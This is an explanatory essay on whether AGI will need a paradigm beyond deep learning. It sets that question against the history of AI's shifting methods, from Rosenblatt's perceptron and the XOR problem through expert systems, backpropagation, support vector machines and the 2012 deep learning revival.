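# Whether AGI will require a paradigm beyond deep learning, and the record of paradigm shifts in AI

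## What would count as a new paradigm in AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one using deep learning, the family of methods that has led the field since about 2012. Other methods led before that, and some researchers expect AGI to need another change of method, which they often call a "new paradigm". The phrase has no settled meaning. Some people use it for a new way of training the same kind of model, while others would reserve it for a system that does not use neural networks.

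### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, define it as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure using ten equally weighted abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on their scale in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to such definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Today's systems fall further short of a definition that requires memory for new experience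 than of one that counts only finished tasks.

In symbolic AI, which dominated the field's early decades, people write explicit symbols and rules, and a program draws inferences from them. Its best-known products were expert systems, such as the medical program Mycin. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a typical rule linking excess bilirubin in the blood to pallor. If a patient looked unusually pale, the program stored the symptom in short-term memory, found the matching rule in long-term memory, and suggested excess bilirubin as a possible cause.

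A neural network contains no such rules. It is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths, or weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output and then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

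new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

Backpropagation calculates the term in brackets for every weight, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. Deep learning is this whole procedure applied to networks with many layers. An image network learns which features to detect without anyone writing them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

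Most leading systems now share one network design, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the model give more weight to the most relevant parts of the input, such as the earlier noun that a pronoun refers to. A large language model (LLM) is a large network, nearly always a transformer, that developers first train to predict text. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then train the model to follow instructions, reason and act. A model's training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

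### Kuhn's paradigms and Dhar's four

Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm" in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He used it in two senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, techniques and values. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a particular achievement that later researchers copy, such as Newton's *Principia*.

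While a paradigm holds, scientists practise what Kuhn called normal science. They solve puzzles with familiar methods and ignore or explain away anomalies, which are results that do not fit. Sometimes anomalies become so troublesome that researchers lose confidence in the whole approach. Kuhn called this a crisis. If a rival paradigm then takes over, the change is a revolution. The rival has to solve most of the puzzles that caused the crisis, though it may give up some of the old paradigm's explanations. Kuhn also held that work done under different paradigms is "incommensurable", meaning that there is no common measure for comparing it.

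Dhar applies this scheme to AI and finds four paradigms, each of which broke through a bottleneck that had stalled the one before.

| Paradigm | Source of knowledge | Exemplar | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems (late 1960s to late 1980s) | Human experts | If–then rules | Getting experts' knowledge into rules |
| Machine learning (from the late 1980s) | Databases as well | Rules or networks that an algorithm fits to labelled examples | Describing raw data in terms the algorithm can use |
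| Deep learning | Images, sound and text as well | Deep neural networks | A separate model for each application |
| General intelligence | Nearly everything people have put online | Pretrained deep neural networks | Opacity and lack of trust |

The bottlenecks were practical. Experts and programmers could spend years or even decades on one expert system, which became brittle as it grew. Machine learning removed much of that labour, but someone still had to turn a medical scan into terms such as "inflammation" before an algorithm could learn from it. Deep networks could take in the scan directly. Dhar expects something else to replace the present paradigm, and leaves open whether a remedy for its opacity will come from inside it, from a new paradigm or from a merger of symbolic and neural methods.

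The fourth row of the table is the weakest example of a paradigm shift. Dhar acknowledges that it has the same exemplar as the third, the deep neural network, so the paradigm did not change in Kuhn's narrow sense. But the scope of a single model did. A hospital's pneumonia predictor worked only for pneumonia and perhaps only in that hospital, whereas a pretrained model could discuss pneumonia and many other subjects. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Zhang, 2022) divides the same history into two main paradigms, symbolism and connectionism (the neural-network tradition), which have run side by side since the middle of the last century. Whether AI has had one change of paradigm or three therefore depends on how its history is divided, which makes the number hard to extrapolate from.

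### Where the fit is loose

In Kuhn's account of the natural sciences, a mature science has one paradigm at a time, and competing schools belong to an immature, "pre-paradigm" stage. AI has had competing schools throughout. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, prefer the term "model-type" for families such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines (which separate classes of examples by the widest possible margin). They find that, much as in Kuhn's account, researchers commit to a model-type, treat one striking success as a sign of more to come, and blame its failures on too little data or computing power. But a model-type is not a theory, so an experiment can't contradict it as it could contradict Newton's laws. It can only show that a neural network, for example, did badly at some task.

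Researchers also test rival AI methods on the same benchmarks, which Kuhn's account of incommensurable paradigms would not predict. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a benchmark as a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. Researchers can enter any method. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), traces how this arrangement let researchers rank learning algorithms by their results on data held back from training, and how it became central to applied machine learning and remained so for decades.

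However, shared tests are not neutral. Dotan and Milli point to ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million images whose annual contest helped to establish deep learning. Deep networks typically need a great deal of data and computing power, and other types of model often do better when data is scarce, so a contest built on a few hundred images might have produced a different ranking. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a related argument by Koch and Peterson that narrow benchmarks were partly responsible for the rapid decline of several rival methods after about 2014. So some incommensurability remains in the choice of what to measure. A future challenger to deep learning could go largely unnoticed for a while if it were better at something that no prominent leaderboard measures.

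### Three sizes of change

Historians disagree about how many paradigms AI has had, so it is more useful to classify a proposal by how much of the existing machinery it would replace. The smallest change is a new recipe, meaning a new way to train or use today's LLMs. A larger change introduces a new architecture or training objective but stays within deep learning, because the system is still a many-layered trained network. The largest change goes beyond deep learning, to a system that relies mainly on something other than many-layered networks trained to reduce error. The size of the change doesn't indicate how much ability will improve, since a new recipe can bring an enormous gain and a change beyond deep learning can bring none.

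The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a similar approach in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He lists the landmarks leading to current LLMs as neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early many-layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots refined with human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. He then treats the list as an evolutionary tree and asks what the last common ancestor of LLMs and AGI will be. If the two lines split after 2017, AGI needs a change of recipe. If they split between 2010 and 2017, it needs a change within deep learning. If they split earlier, it probably needs a change beyond deep learning.

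Alexander guesses that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. In Alexander's reading, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun accepts that deep learning could lead to AGI but not that LLMs could, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Marcus's view reveals a flaw in the tree metaphor, because every ancestor on the tree is a neural network, but a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods would also have a symbolic parent.

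Genewein and colleagues instead make a single distinction, between "evolutions" of the current paradigm and paradigm shifts. In the current paradigm, as they describe it, developers pre-train large transformers on human-generated data, fine-tune them in several stages and freeze their weights, then raise performance further with extra reasoning time, document retrieval and tools. An addition counts as an evolution if a large, active research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. Their examples include much longer context and continual learning, in which a model keeps gaining lasting knowledge and skills from experience after its main training. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic and harder to foresee. Examples include completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, perhaps running on brain-like hardware.

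The line between an evolution of the current paradigm and a shift to a new one depends partly on how many people are working on an idea, so an idea could cross it just by becoming popular. World models are internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. Explicit representations of them appear among the possible shifts, but "robust internal world models" appear among the evolutions. The middle of the three sizes of change also includes both evolutions and shifts. Genewein and colleagues class Mamba, a network design that could replace the transformer's attention mechanism, as part of the evolution of the current paradigm, while a more radical network design would be a shift, though both would be changes within deep learning.

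### Four examples

Training models to reason at length is a change of recipe. Developers reward a model for answers they can verify, such as those in mathematics or programming, and the model learns to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The method needs more computing power both in training and in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. The programmer who blogs as antirez mentions people who say that chains of thought fundamentally changed the nature of LLMs. That may be true of the models' behaviour, but the machinery is largely the same, since the underlying network can still be a transformer with weights set by training.

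LeCun's preferred architecture is a change within deep learning. It learns to predict an abstract representation of missing or future input instead of the next word. It would displace the LLM and much of what companies have built since 2017, but it would still be a many-layered network trained to reduce its error through backpropagation.

A language model paired with a proof checker is harder to classify. A checker such as Lean is purely symbolic software that tests every step of a mathematical proof against fixed logical rules. The model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after a rejection. Genewein and colleagues include a Lean-formalised proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups, among the things AI can now produce. The network does the main work here, because finding a proof is far harder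 than checking one, so the pairing is a change of recipe. This agrees with the DeepMind authors, who treat code interpreters and other external engines as evolutions. If symbolic software instead held the knowledge, planned the argument and chose each step, and the language model only put the result into English, the system would be a change beyond deep learning. There is no obvious point between these two designs at which the main work shifts from the network to the symbolic software.

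A system of hand-written rules, like the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, would clearly be outside deep learning, but it would also be a return to an old approach. So even the largest change in methods might not involve a new idea.

### Same facts, different verdicts

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, and they list better memory among the missing ingredients. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), also wanted long-term memory that a system can reliably write to and read from. He would count it as a paradigm shift if LLMs became one component of a larger architecture with a discrete memory for symbolic propositions. Genewein and colleagues treat large retrieval systems, which give a model an updateable external store, as one more evolution of the current paradigm. The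 two designs can differ, since retrieval often returns ordinary text and Marcus has explicit propositions in mind. But an LLM that looked up and revised statements in a database would fit both descriptions. Both camps could agree on how such a system worked and how well, yet Marcus would call it a new paradigm and Genewein and colleagues would not.

Marcus ran into the same difficulty when Alexander offered to bet on these questions in 2022. One proposed bet concerned a "deep learning based model", and Marcus objected that the phrase might cover a hybrid in which deep learning was only one of a dozen mechanisms. Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and Alexander put it at 60%. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to tell how much of that gap reflects different expectations about the technology.

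The claim that AGI "needs" a new paradigm is also easy to confuse with the claim that a new paradigm would help. In 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, bet that there is another architecture still to find, as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs, the earlier networks that read text one word at a time. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), took this as an admission that AGI requires such a discovery. In the quoted remarks, Altman claimed only that the architecture can be found and would be a large improvement. LSTMs and transformers are also both trained neural networks, so a step of the same kind would be a change within deep learning. Someone could agree with Altman and still think that transformers would reach AGI without the new architecture, only later or at greater cost.

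## Why did neural networks fall out of favour twice, and why did they return?

Neural networks are older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from the mid-1950s. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modelled the nerve cell as a simple unit that fires if the weighted total of its inputs passes a threshold. Six years later the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that such cells could learn by strengthening the connection between any two that are repeatedly active together. Over the next six decades, researchers twice embraced and then largely abandoned networks of these units. Both times, critics raised a sound technical objection but concluded more from it than it supported.

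### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, published the design of a learning machine, the perceptron, in 1958. The hardware version, the Mark I, had a "retina" of 400 photoelectric cells. These fed a layer of association units through fixed wiring, and the association units fed the output through adjustable connections, the only ones that could learn. Electric motors turned the dials that stored the weights, according to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural and symbolic AI.

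For a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the calculation is:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is the threshold. After each training example, the machine adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (correct output − actual output) × input

The learning rule changes the weights only when the unit gives a wrong answer. If the unit gives 0 when it should give 1, the rule raises the weights on its active inputs and lowers the threshold. It does the reverse if the unit gives 1 when it should give 0. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. The proof does not cover tasks for which no such setting exists.

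The US Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, announced it at a press conference in July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704, and in 97 of 100 trials it correctly reported whether a square was on the left or right of its field. The *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected such a machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the demonstration was less impressive than it sounded, because the perceptron treated two images as alike if they lit up many of the same cells. It would not have recognised squares on the left and right as the same shape, nor could it have told squares from triangles of similar size if either could appear on either side.

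Rosenblatt knew the perceptron had limits. His 1962 book on perceptrons listed fifteen unsolved problems, including the lack of an efficient way to train the connections before the last layer. He was most pessimistic about getting perceptrons to separate a figure from its background and recognise spatial relations. He blamed newspapers for exaggerating what the perceptron could do, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though in 1959 he had called it a machine "capable of having original ideas".

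### The XOR problem

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out what perceptrons could not do in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The best-known example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a single unit would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- inputs 0 and 0, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0, output 1: w₁ > θ
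- inputs 0 and 1, output 1: w₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. The last inequality requires the opposite, so no weights can work, however long the training lasts. Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and a single unit can only divide them with one straight line. The two corners that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, so no line can separate them from the other two.

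A hidden layer of two units, placed between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. Let h₁ fire if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means that at least one input is on. Let h₂ fire if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means that both are. The output unit then fires if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
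| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Mark I could have computed XOR if one of its association units happened to respond only to both inputs together. Minsky and Papert's more serious results were about perceptrons whose association units each take input from a limited number of points on the retina. They proved that such a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit takes input from the whole retina. They also proved that, for a perceptron to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points a unit must take input from grows without limit as the retina gets larger. An ordinary computer program can easily do both tasks by working through the points one at a time.

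These theorems are correct, but they do not apply to networks with several trained layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for those networks, and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers could represent functions such as XOR, but they had no dependable way to find the weights. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change to a hidden weight usually has no effect on the final answer and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. There was evidence against the "sterile" verdict before the book came out. In 1967 Shun'ichi Amari in Japan published a method for training a multilayer network by small error-reducing steps, and his student Saito used it in computer experiments to separate classes that no straight line could divide.

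### Did a book kill the field?

In the usual telling, *Perceptrons* ended the first era of neural networks. Minsky encouraged this version in 1981, when he told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, which "put a stop to those". Papert's essay *One AI or Many?* retells the story as an ironic fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

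Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that the decline had begun well before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning rule was proving useful. Another team, at the Stanford Research Institute, lost the funding for its neural network machine in 1966 and switched to a robotics project based on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on but could not pay for the larger machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that his office had 40 or 50 thousand dollars to offer, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions but had chosen symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared.

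The book and the decline were connected, however. Minsky and Papert began their project in the early 1960s, partly because they thought perceptrons were a waste of research money, and their arguments circulated for years before they published them. Olazaran calls the book a "last push". Widrow considered its theorems irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had been building, but by then he had left the field and saw no practical reason to return to say so. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

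A proof about single-layer machines came to count against neural networks in general. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this to the rise of symbolic AI, whose leaders were establishing their own approach as the legitimate one. In 1963, the editors of the main early collection of AI papers had left out neural networks, saying that progress on them was "barely discernible". In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own.

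Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology that holds that a theory's technical superiority results from winning a controversy and so cannot explain the win. His interviews are useful even to readers who reject this view, and some of them point the other way. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt and resented the attacks from MIT, still thought a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. The dates suggest that *Perceptrons* confirmed a decline already under way. It also gave people who had never worked on neural networks a respectable reason to ignore them, which probably prolonged the decline.

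### The 1970s: no general winter

Minsky's claim that ten years then passed without another significant paper on the subject may be nearly true of perceptrons in the narrow sense, but it is wrong about neural networks. Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw in Europe, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Amari in Japan kept studying associative memory, networks that organise themselves without a teacher, and how maps of neural connections form in the brain. Olazaran notes that much of this work belonged to neuroscience and psychology, and that Europe was relatively stronger in it than before. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko, working in Ukraine, published a way to train multilayer networks one layer at a time, and in 1971 he described one with the equivalent of eight layers. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics of backpropagation in its modern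 form in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, and Paul Werbos arrived at it independently in a doctoral thesis of 1974.

Histories often call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI as a whole. They usually connect it to a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, which criticised British AI research, and to new rules that required ARPA to fund only work with a direct military use. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, disputes the label. Membership of the main American special-interest group for AI almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, from 1,241 to 3,500. The cuts mattered most at a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs of the period. Membership measures interest, not scientific progress, but its growth rules out a general collapse.

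Neural networks had some of their worst years while AI as a whole was expanding, when the growing field was symbolic. They returned to fashion just before the whole field slumped. An "AI winter" is therefore a poor guide to how any particular method is doing.

### Expert systems, from boom to slump

Symbolic AI began with general reasoning in domains such as chess, logic puzzles and simulated toy blocks. In the 1970s its researchers concluded that intelligence also required a great deal of knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford developed a method in which a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote down if–then rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert when the program made a mistake. Feigenbaum believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's judgement.

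The showpiece was XCON, an expert system that turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into workable configurations. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, it started with 480 rules, and DEC put the yearly savings from it and a sister system at over $40 million. Start-ups multiplied and sold expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language favoured in symbolic AI. Japan announced a "Fifth Generation" computer project, and American and European governments responded with their own programmes. Neural networks had almost disappeared from the curriculum. Patrick Winston's leading AI textbook did not mention them, and its main rival, by Elaine Rich, gave them two dismissive sentences.

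Expert systems then proved expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff just to maintain its internal ones, and few companies could afford anything similar. The systems were supposed to replace scarce experts, but they created a need for new ones. Cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for Lisp workstations. The US military abandoned its flagship plan for an autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the start-ups began to fail. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale had described almost exactly this sequence as a worst case. The slump lasted about two decades, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

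Programs built on hand-written rules, such as XCON, had worked within limits. But they could not learn, so people had to update XCON whenever DEC changed its products. The Cyc project began in the 1980s with the aim of writing down the everyday knowledge that encyclopaedia writers assume readers have. It has accumulated 30 million rules but has not achieved its founder's aim of a system that could learn the rest by reading.

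The revival of neural networks was well under way by 1986, when expert systems were still booming, so the later failure of expert systems does not explain it. The weakness of symbolic AI in speech and image recognition helped the revival, as did cheaper computers, which let researchers outside the favoured laboratories run their own experiments.

### Backpropagation and the revival of 1986

In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton, a British psychologist turned computer scientist, and James Anderson organised a meeting of biologists, physicists and computer scientists in La Jolla, California. The meeting led to a research group that published two volumes in 1986, titled *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Cardon and colleagues say that the group chose this name to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism". One of its arguments, put forward by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard in 1982, was that the brain performs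 a very large number of simple operations at once. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, yet a person can recognise a face in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must do it in fewer than about a hundred steps. AI programs of the time needed millions.

The most important technical contribution was backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986. It depends on replacing the abrupt threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the effect of a hidden weight is then a simple product:

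change in error per unit change in hidden weight = error signal at the output × weight from hidden unit to output × slope of the hidden unit's curve × input

The second factor assigns each hidden unit its share of the error. If a hidden unit has a strong connection to an output that came out too high, the procedure adjusts its incoming weights to make it less active. Training can find units such as h₁ and h₂, or equivalent ones, so nobody has to design them by hand. Rumelhart's group trained small networks on XOR and on the odd-or-even problem, both familiar from *Perceptrons*.

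Backpropagation refuted the "sterile" judgement without disproving any of the book's theorems. It lacked a guarantee like Rosenblatt's. Minsky and Papert had wondered whether someone would discover a "powerful convergence theorem" for multilayer machines, and nobody had. The networks worked on enough problems to be worth using, but their critics returned to the missing guarantee a few years later.

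Yann LeCun, then at AT&T Bell Labs, provided the best evidence that neural networks had practical value. In 1989 he and his colleagues trained one to read handwritten postcode digits, using 9,298 examples from the US Postal Service. Their convolutional network applied copies of the same small detector to every part of the image, so it needed far fewer separate weights and could detect a stroke wherever it occurred. This partly solved the old problem of recognising the same square on the left and right of an image, and it depended on building some knowledge of images into the design. By the late 1990s a descendant of this system was reading several million bank cheques a day.

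### Support vector machines and the second fall

Deeper networks should have been able to do more, but they were hard to train. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed one reason in 1991. As the error signal travels back through a network, each layer multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the layer's activation function. For the standard S-shaped function, that slope is never more than one quarter. With weights of around 1, ten layers therefore shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the early layers hardly learn, a problem known as vanishing gradients. Datasets were also small, so a large network could memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones.

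Support vector machines, which appeared in 1992, seemed to offer a cleaner alternative. Like a perceptron, a support vector machine draws a flat boundary between two classes, but it picks the one with the widest margin. For tasks that need a curved boundary, it uses a fixed formula, the kernel, which in effect adds new features to the data. For XOR, if the product x₁x₂ becomes a third input, a flat boundary is enough, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is greater than 0.5 if and only if exactly one of the original inputs is 1. People choose the kernel, and the machine learns only the final boundary.

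Such training is a convex problem, so the error surface has no false valleys and the algorithm can always reach the lowest point. A neural network's error surface may have many valleys, and training may stop in a poor one. Researchers interviewed by Cardon and colleagues said that reviewers repeatedly raised this objection. One recalled that it was impossible to publish work on neural networks until about 2010, and that when LeCun visited their laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him.

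*Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reports an observation made in 2000 by the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the leading conference on neural computation. They had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while having "support vector machines" was positively correlated with it. This doesn't prove prejudice, since the submissions on neural networks may have been weaker, but it fits the interviews.

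The same paper contains better evidence that the fashion against neural networks had gone too far. Simard and colleagues worked with MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They enlarged the training set by distorting the images to imitate the natural wobble of a hand. A simple convolutional network then misread 0.4% of the test digits, the best result known at the time. The best support vector machine in their comparison misread 0.6%, but it used a simpler kind of distortion, with which the convolutional network also misread 0.6%. So three years after the NIPS remark, neural networks did at least as well as their successful rival on a test that both camps accepted.

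The objection about convexity was therefore mathematically correct, and support vector machines were often the sensible choice for small datasets. But researchers were wrong to infer from the lack of a guarantee that neural networks would perform poorly. Prejudice held neural networks back, but so did the difficulty of training them. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that perhaps five laboratories in the world could get deep networks to train. Simard and colleagues complained that people thought neural networks needed "arcane black magic", and offered a simplified recipe to show otherwise.

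Research on neural networks continued during this second fall. Cardon and colleagues compared citations to publications that used the vocabulary of neural networks with citations to those that used the vocabulary of symbolic AI, and found that the neural ones moved clearly ahead in the mid-1990s. Their search covered every field of science, so the result includes engineers and others who used neural networks as a tool. Among specialists in machine learning, however, the standing of neural networks had declined. Important designs also date from these years, including the LSTM of 1997, a network with a protected memory that allows error signals to survive over many time steps. According to Communications of the ACM, AI became more pluralistic during the long slump because loss of faith in the old approaches made room for new ones.

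### Canadian money, layer-by-layer training and graphics chips

The researchers who still believed in deep networks formed a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. By Cardon and colleagues' account, their only institutional backing came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which in 2004 set up a programme led by Hinton. The programme paid for meetings and kept the group in touch.

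In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way around the vanishing gradient. They trained the network one layer at a time, starting with the lowest, which learned to capture the regularities in the raw images without labels. They then fixed its weights, used its outputs as the data for a second layer, and continued upwards in the same way. Finally, they used the labels to adjust the whole network together. Each layer was already useful by then, so the early layers no longer had to learn everything from a faint error signal.

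Hinton and colleagues' network misread 1.25% of the MNIST digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine. A 2003 network had misread only 0.4%, but it had a design suited to images and a training set with many distorted copies of the digits. The newer network used neither, which suggested that depth could help with other kinds of data too.

The group also campaigned for neural networks. When the NIPS organisers rejected its proposals in 2007, it held its own meeting nearby and bused participants there. In his talk, LeCun asked who was afraid of non-convex functions and said there was an epidemic of "convexitis" among theorists. He argued that when experiments keep succeeding without a guarantee, the fault lies with the theory. Support vector machines also took a lot of computation to train on large datasets, so their guarantee was less useful where data was most plentiful.

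Faster training on graphics chips resolved much of the dispute over neural networks. Companies had developed the chips for video games, which require the same simple calculation on many pixels at once, and training a neural network requires similar calculations. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford used the chips to train networks of the kind Hinton had introduced, up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor. A year later Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained a network with five hidden layers on distorted MNIST digits and reached an error rate of 0.35%. They used plain backpropagation, without convolution or layer-by-layer preparation.

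Cireşan's result showed that layer-by-layer training, the 2006 breakthrough that had persuaded people to give deep networks another try, was not essential. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported that a simpler unit made it even less necessary. The unit outputs zero for negative totals and passes positive totals through unchanged, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active and the error signal doesn't shrink by a factor of four or more at every layer. Most of what had looked like a basic defect of deep networks was due to the shape of the units' response curve, the starting weights and limited computing power.

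In August 2011 a convolutional network built by Cireşan's group won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, making fewer errors than the human volunteers. Most computer vision researchers were still using other methods, and many changed their minds only after AlexNet, another convolutional network trained on graphics chips, won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

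## Did AI really change its leading method every decade?

By 2012 neural networks had come into fashion three times and gone out twice, with other methods leading in between. People often reduce this history to a rule that AI replaces its leading method about every ten years. If the rule held, deep learning would be overdue for replacement, whatever its merits. The best-known statement of the rule is in journalist Karen Hao's 2019 MIT Technology Review article, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*.

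### Hao's word counts

Hao's team downloaded the abstract of every paper in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post their work, up to 18 November 2018. They then tracked how often certain words appeared from year to year, and found three trends:

- In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers moved from knowledge-based systems, such as expert systems, to machine learning. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most.
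- From the early 2010s, neural networks pulled ahead of other ways of learning from data.
- In the last few years of the data, mentions of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, rose quickly.

Hao cautioned that the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993, although the field dates from the 1950s, and that it contains only a fraction of each year's research. The article nevertheless ends with a list of one leading technique for each decade of AI's entire history. The first two columns below are Hao's list. The third groups the techniques into broader families, and the fourth gives the years for which Hao had any abstracts.

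| Period | Leading technique | Family | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks | Neural | None |
| 1970s | Various symbolic approaches | Symbolic | None |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems | Symbolic | None |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks (variables linked by conditional probabilities) | Statistical | From 1993 |
| 2000s | Support vector machines | Statistical | All years |
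| 2010s | Neural networks | Neural | To November 2018 |

Hao reports that Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought the 2020s "should be no different", in which case the era of deep learning might soon end. Domingos did not name a successor, and joked about wanting to patent the answer. Robitzki repeated the claim more firmly in *The Era of Deep Learning Is Coming to an End*, a short piece for the website Futurism, writing that AI had shifted focus roughly every decade since the 1950s and that enthusiasm for machine learning research seemed to be dying down.

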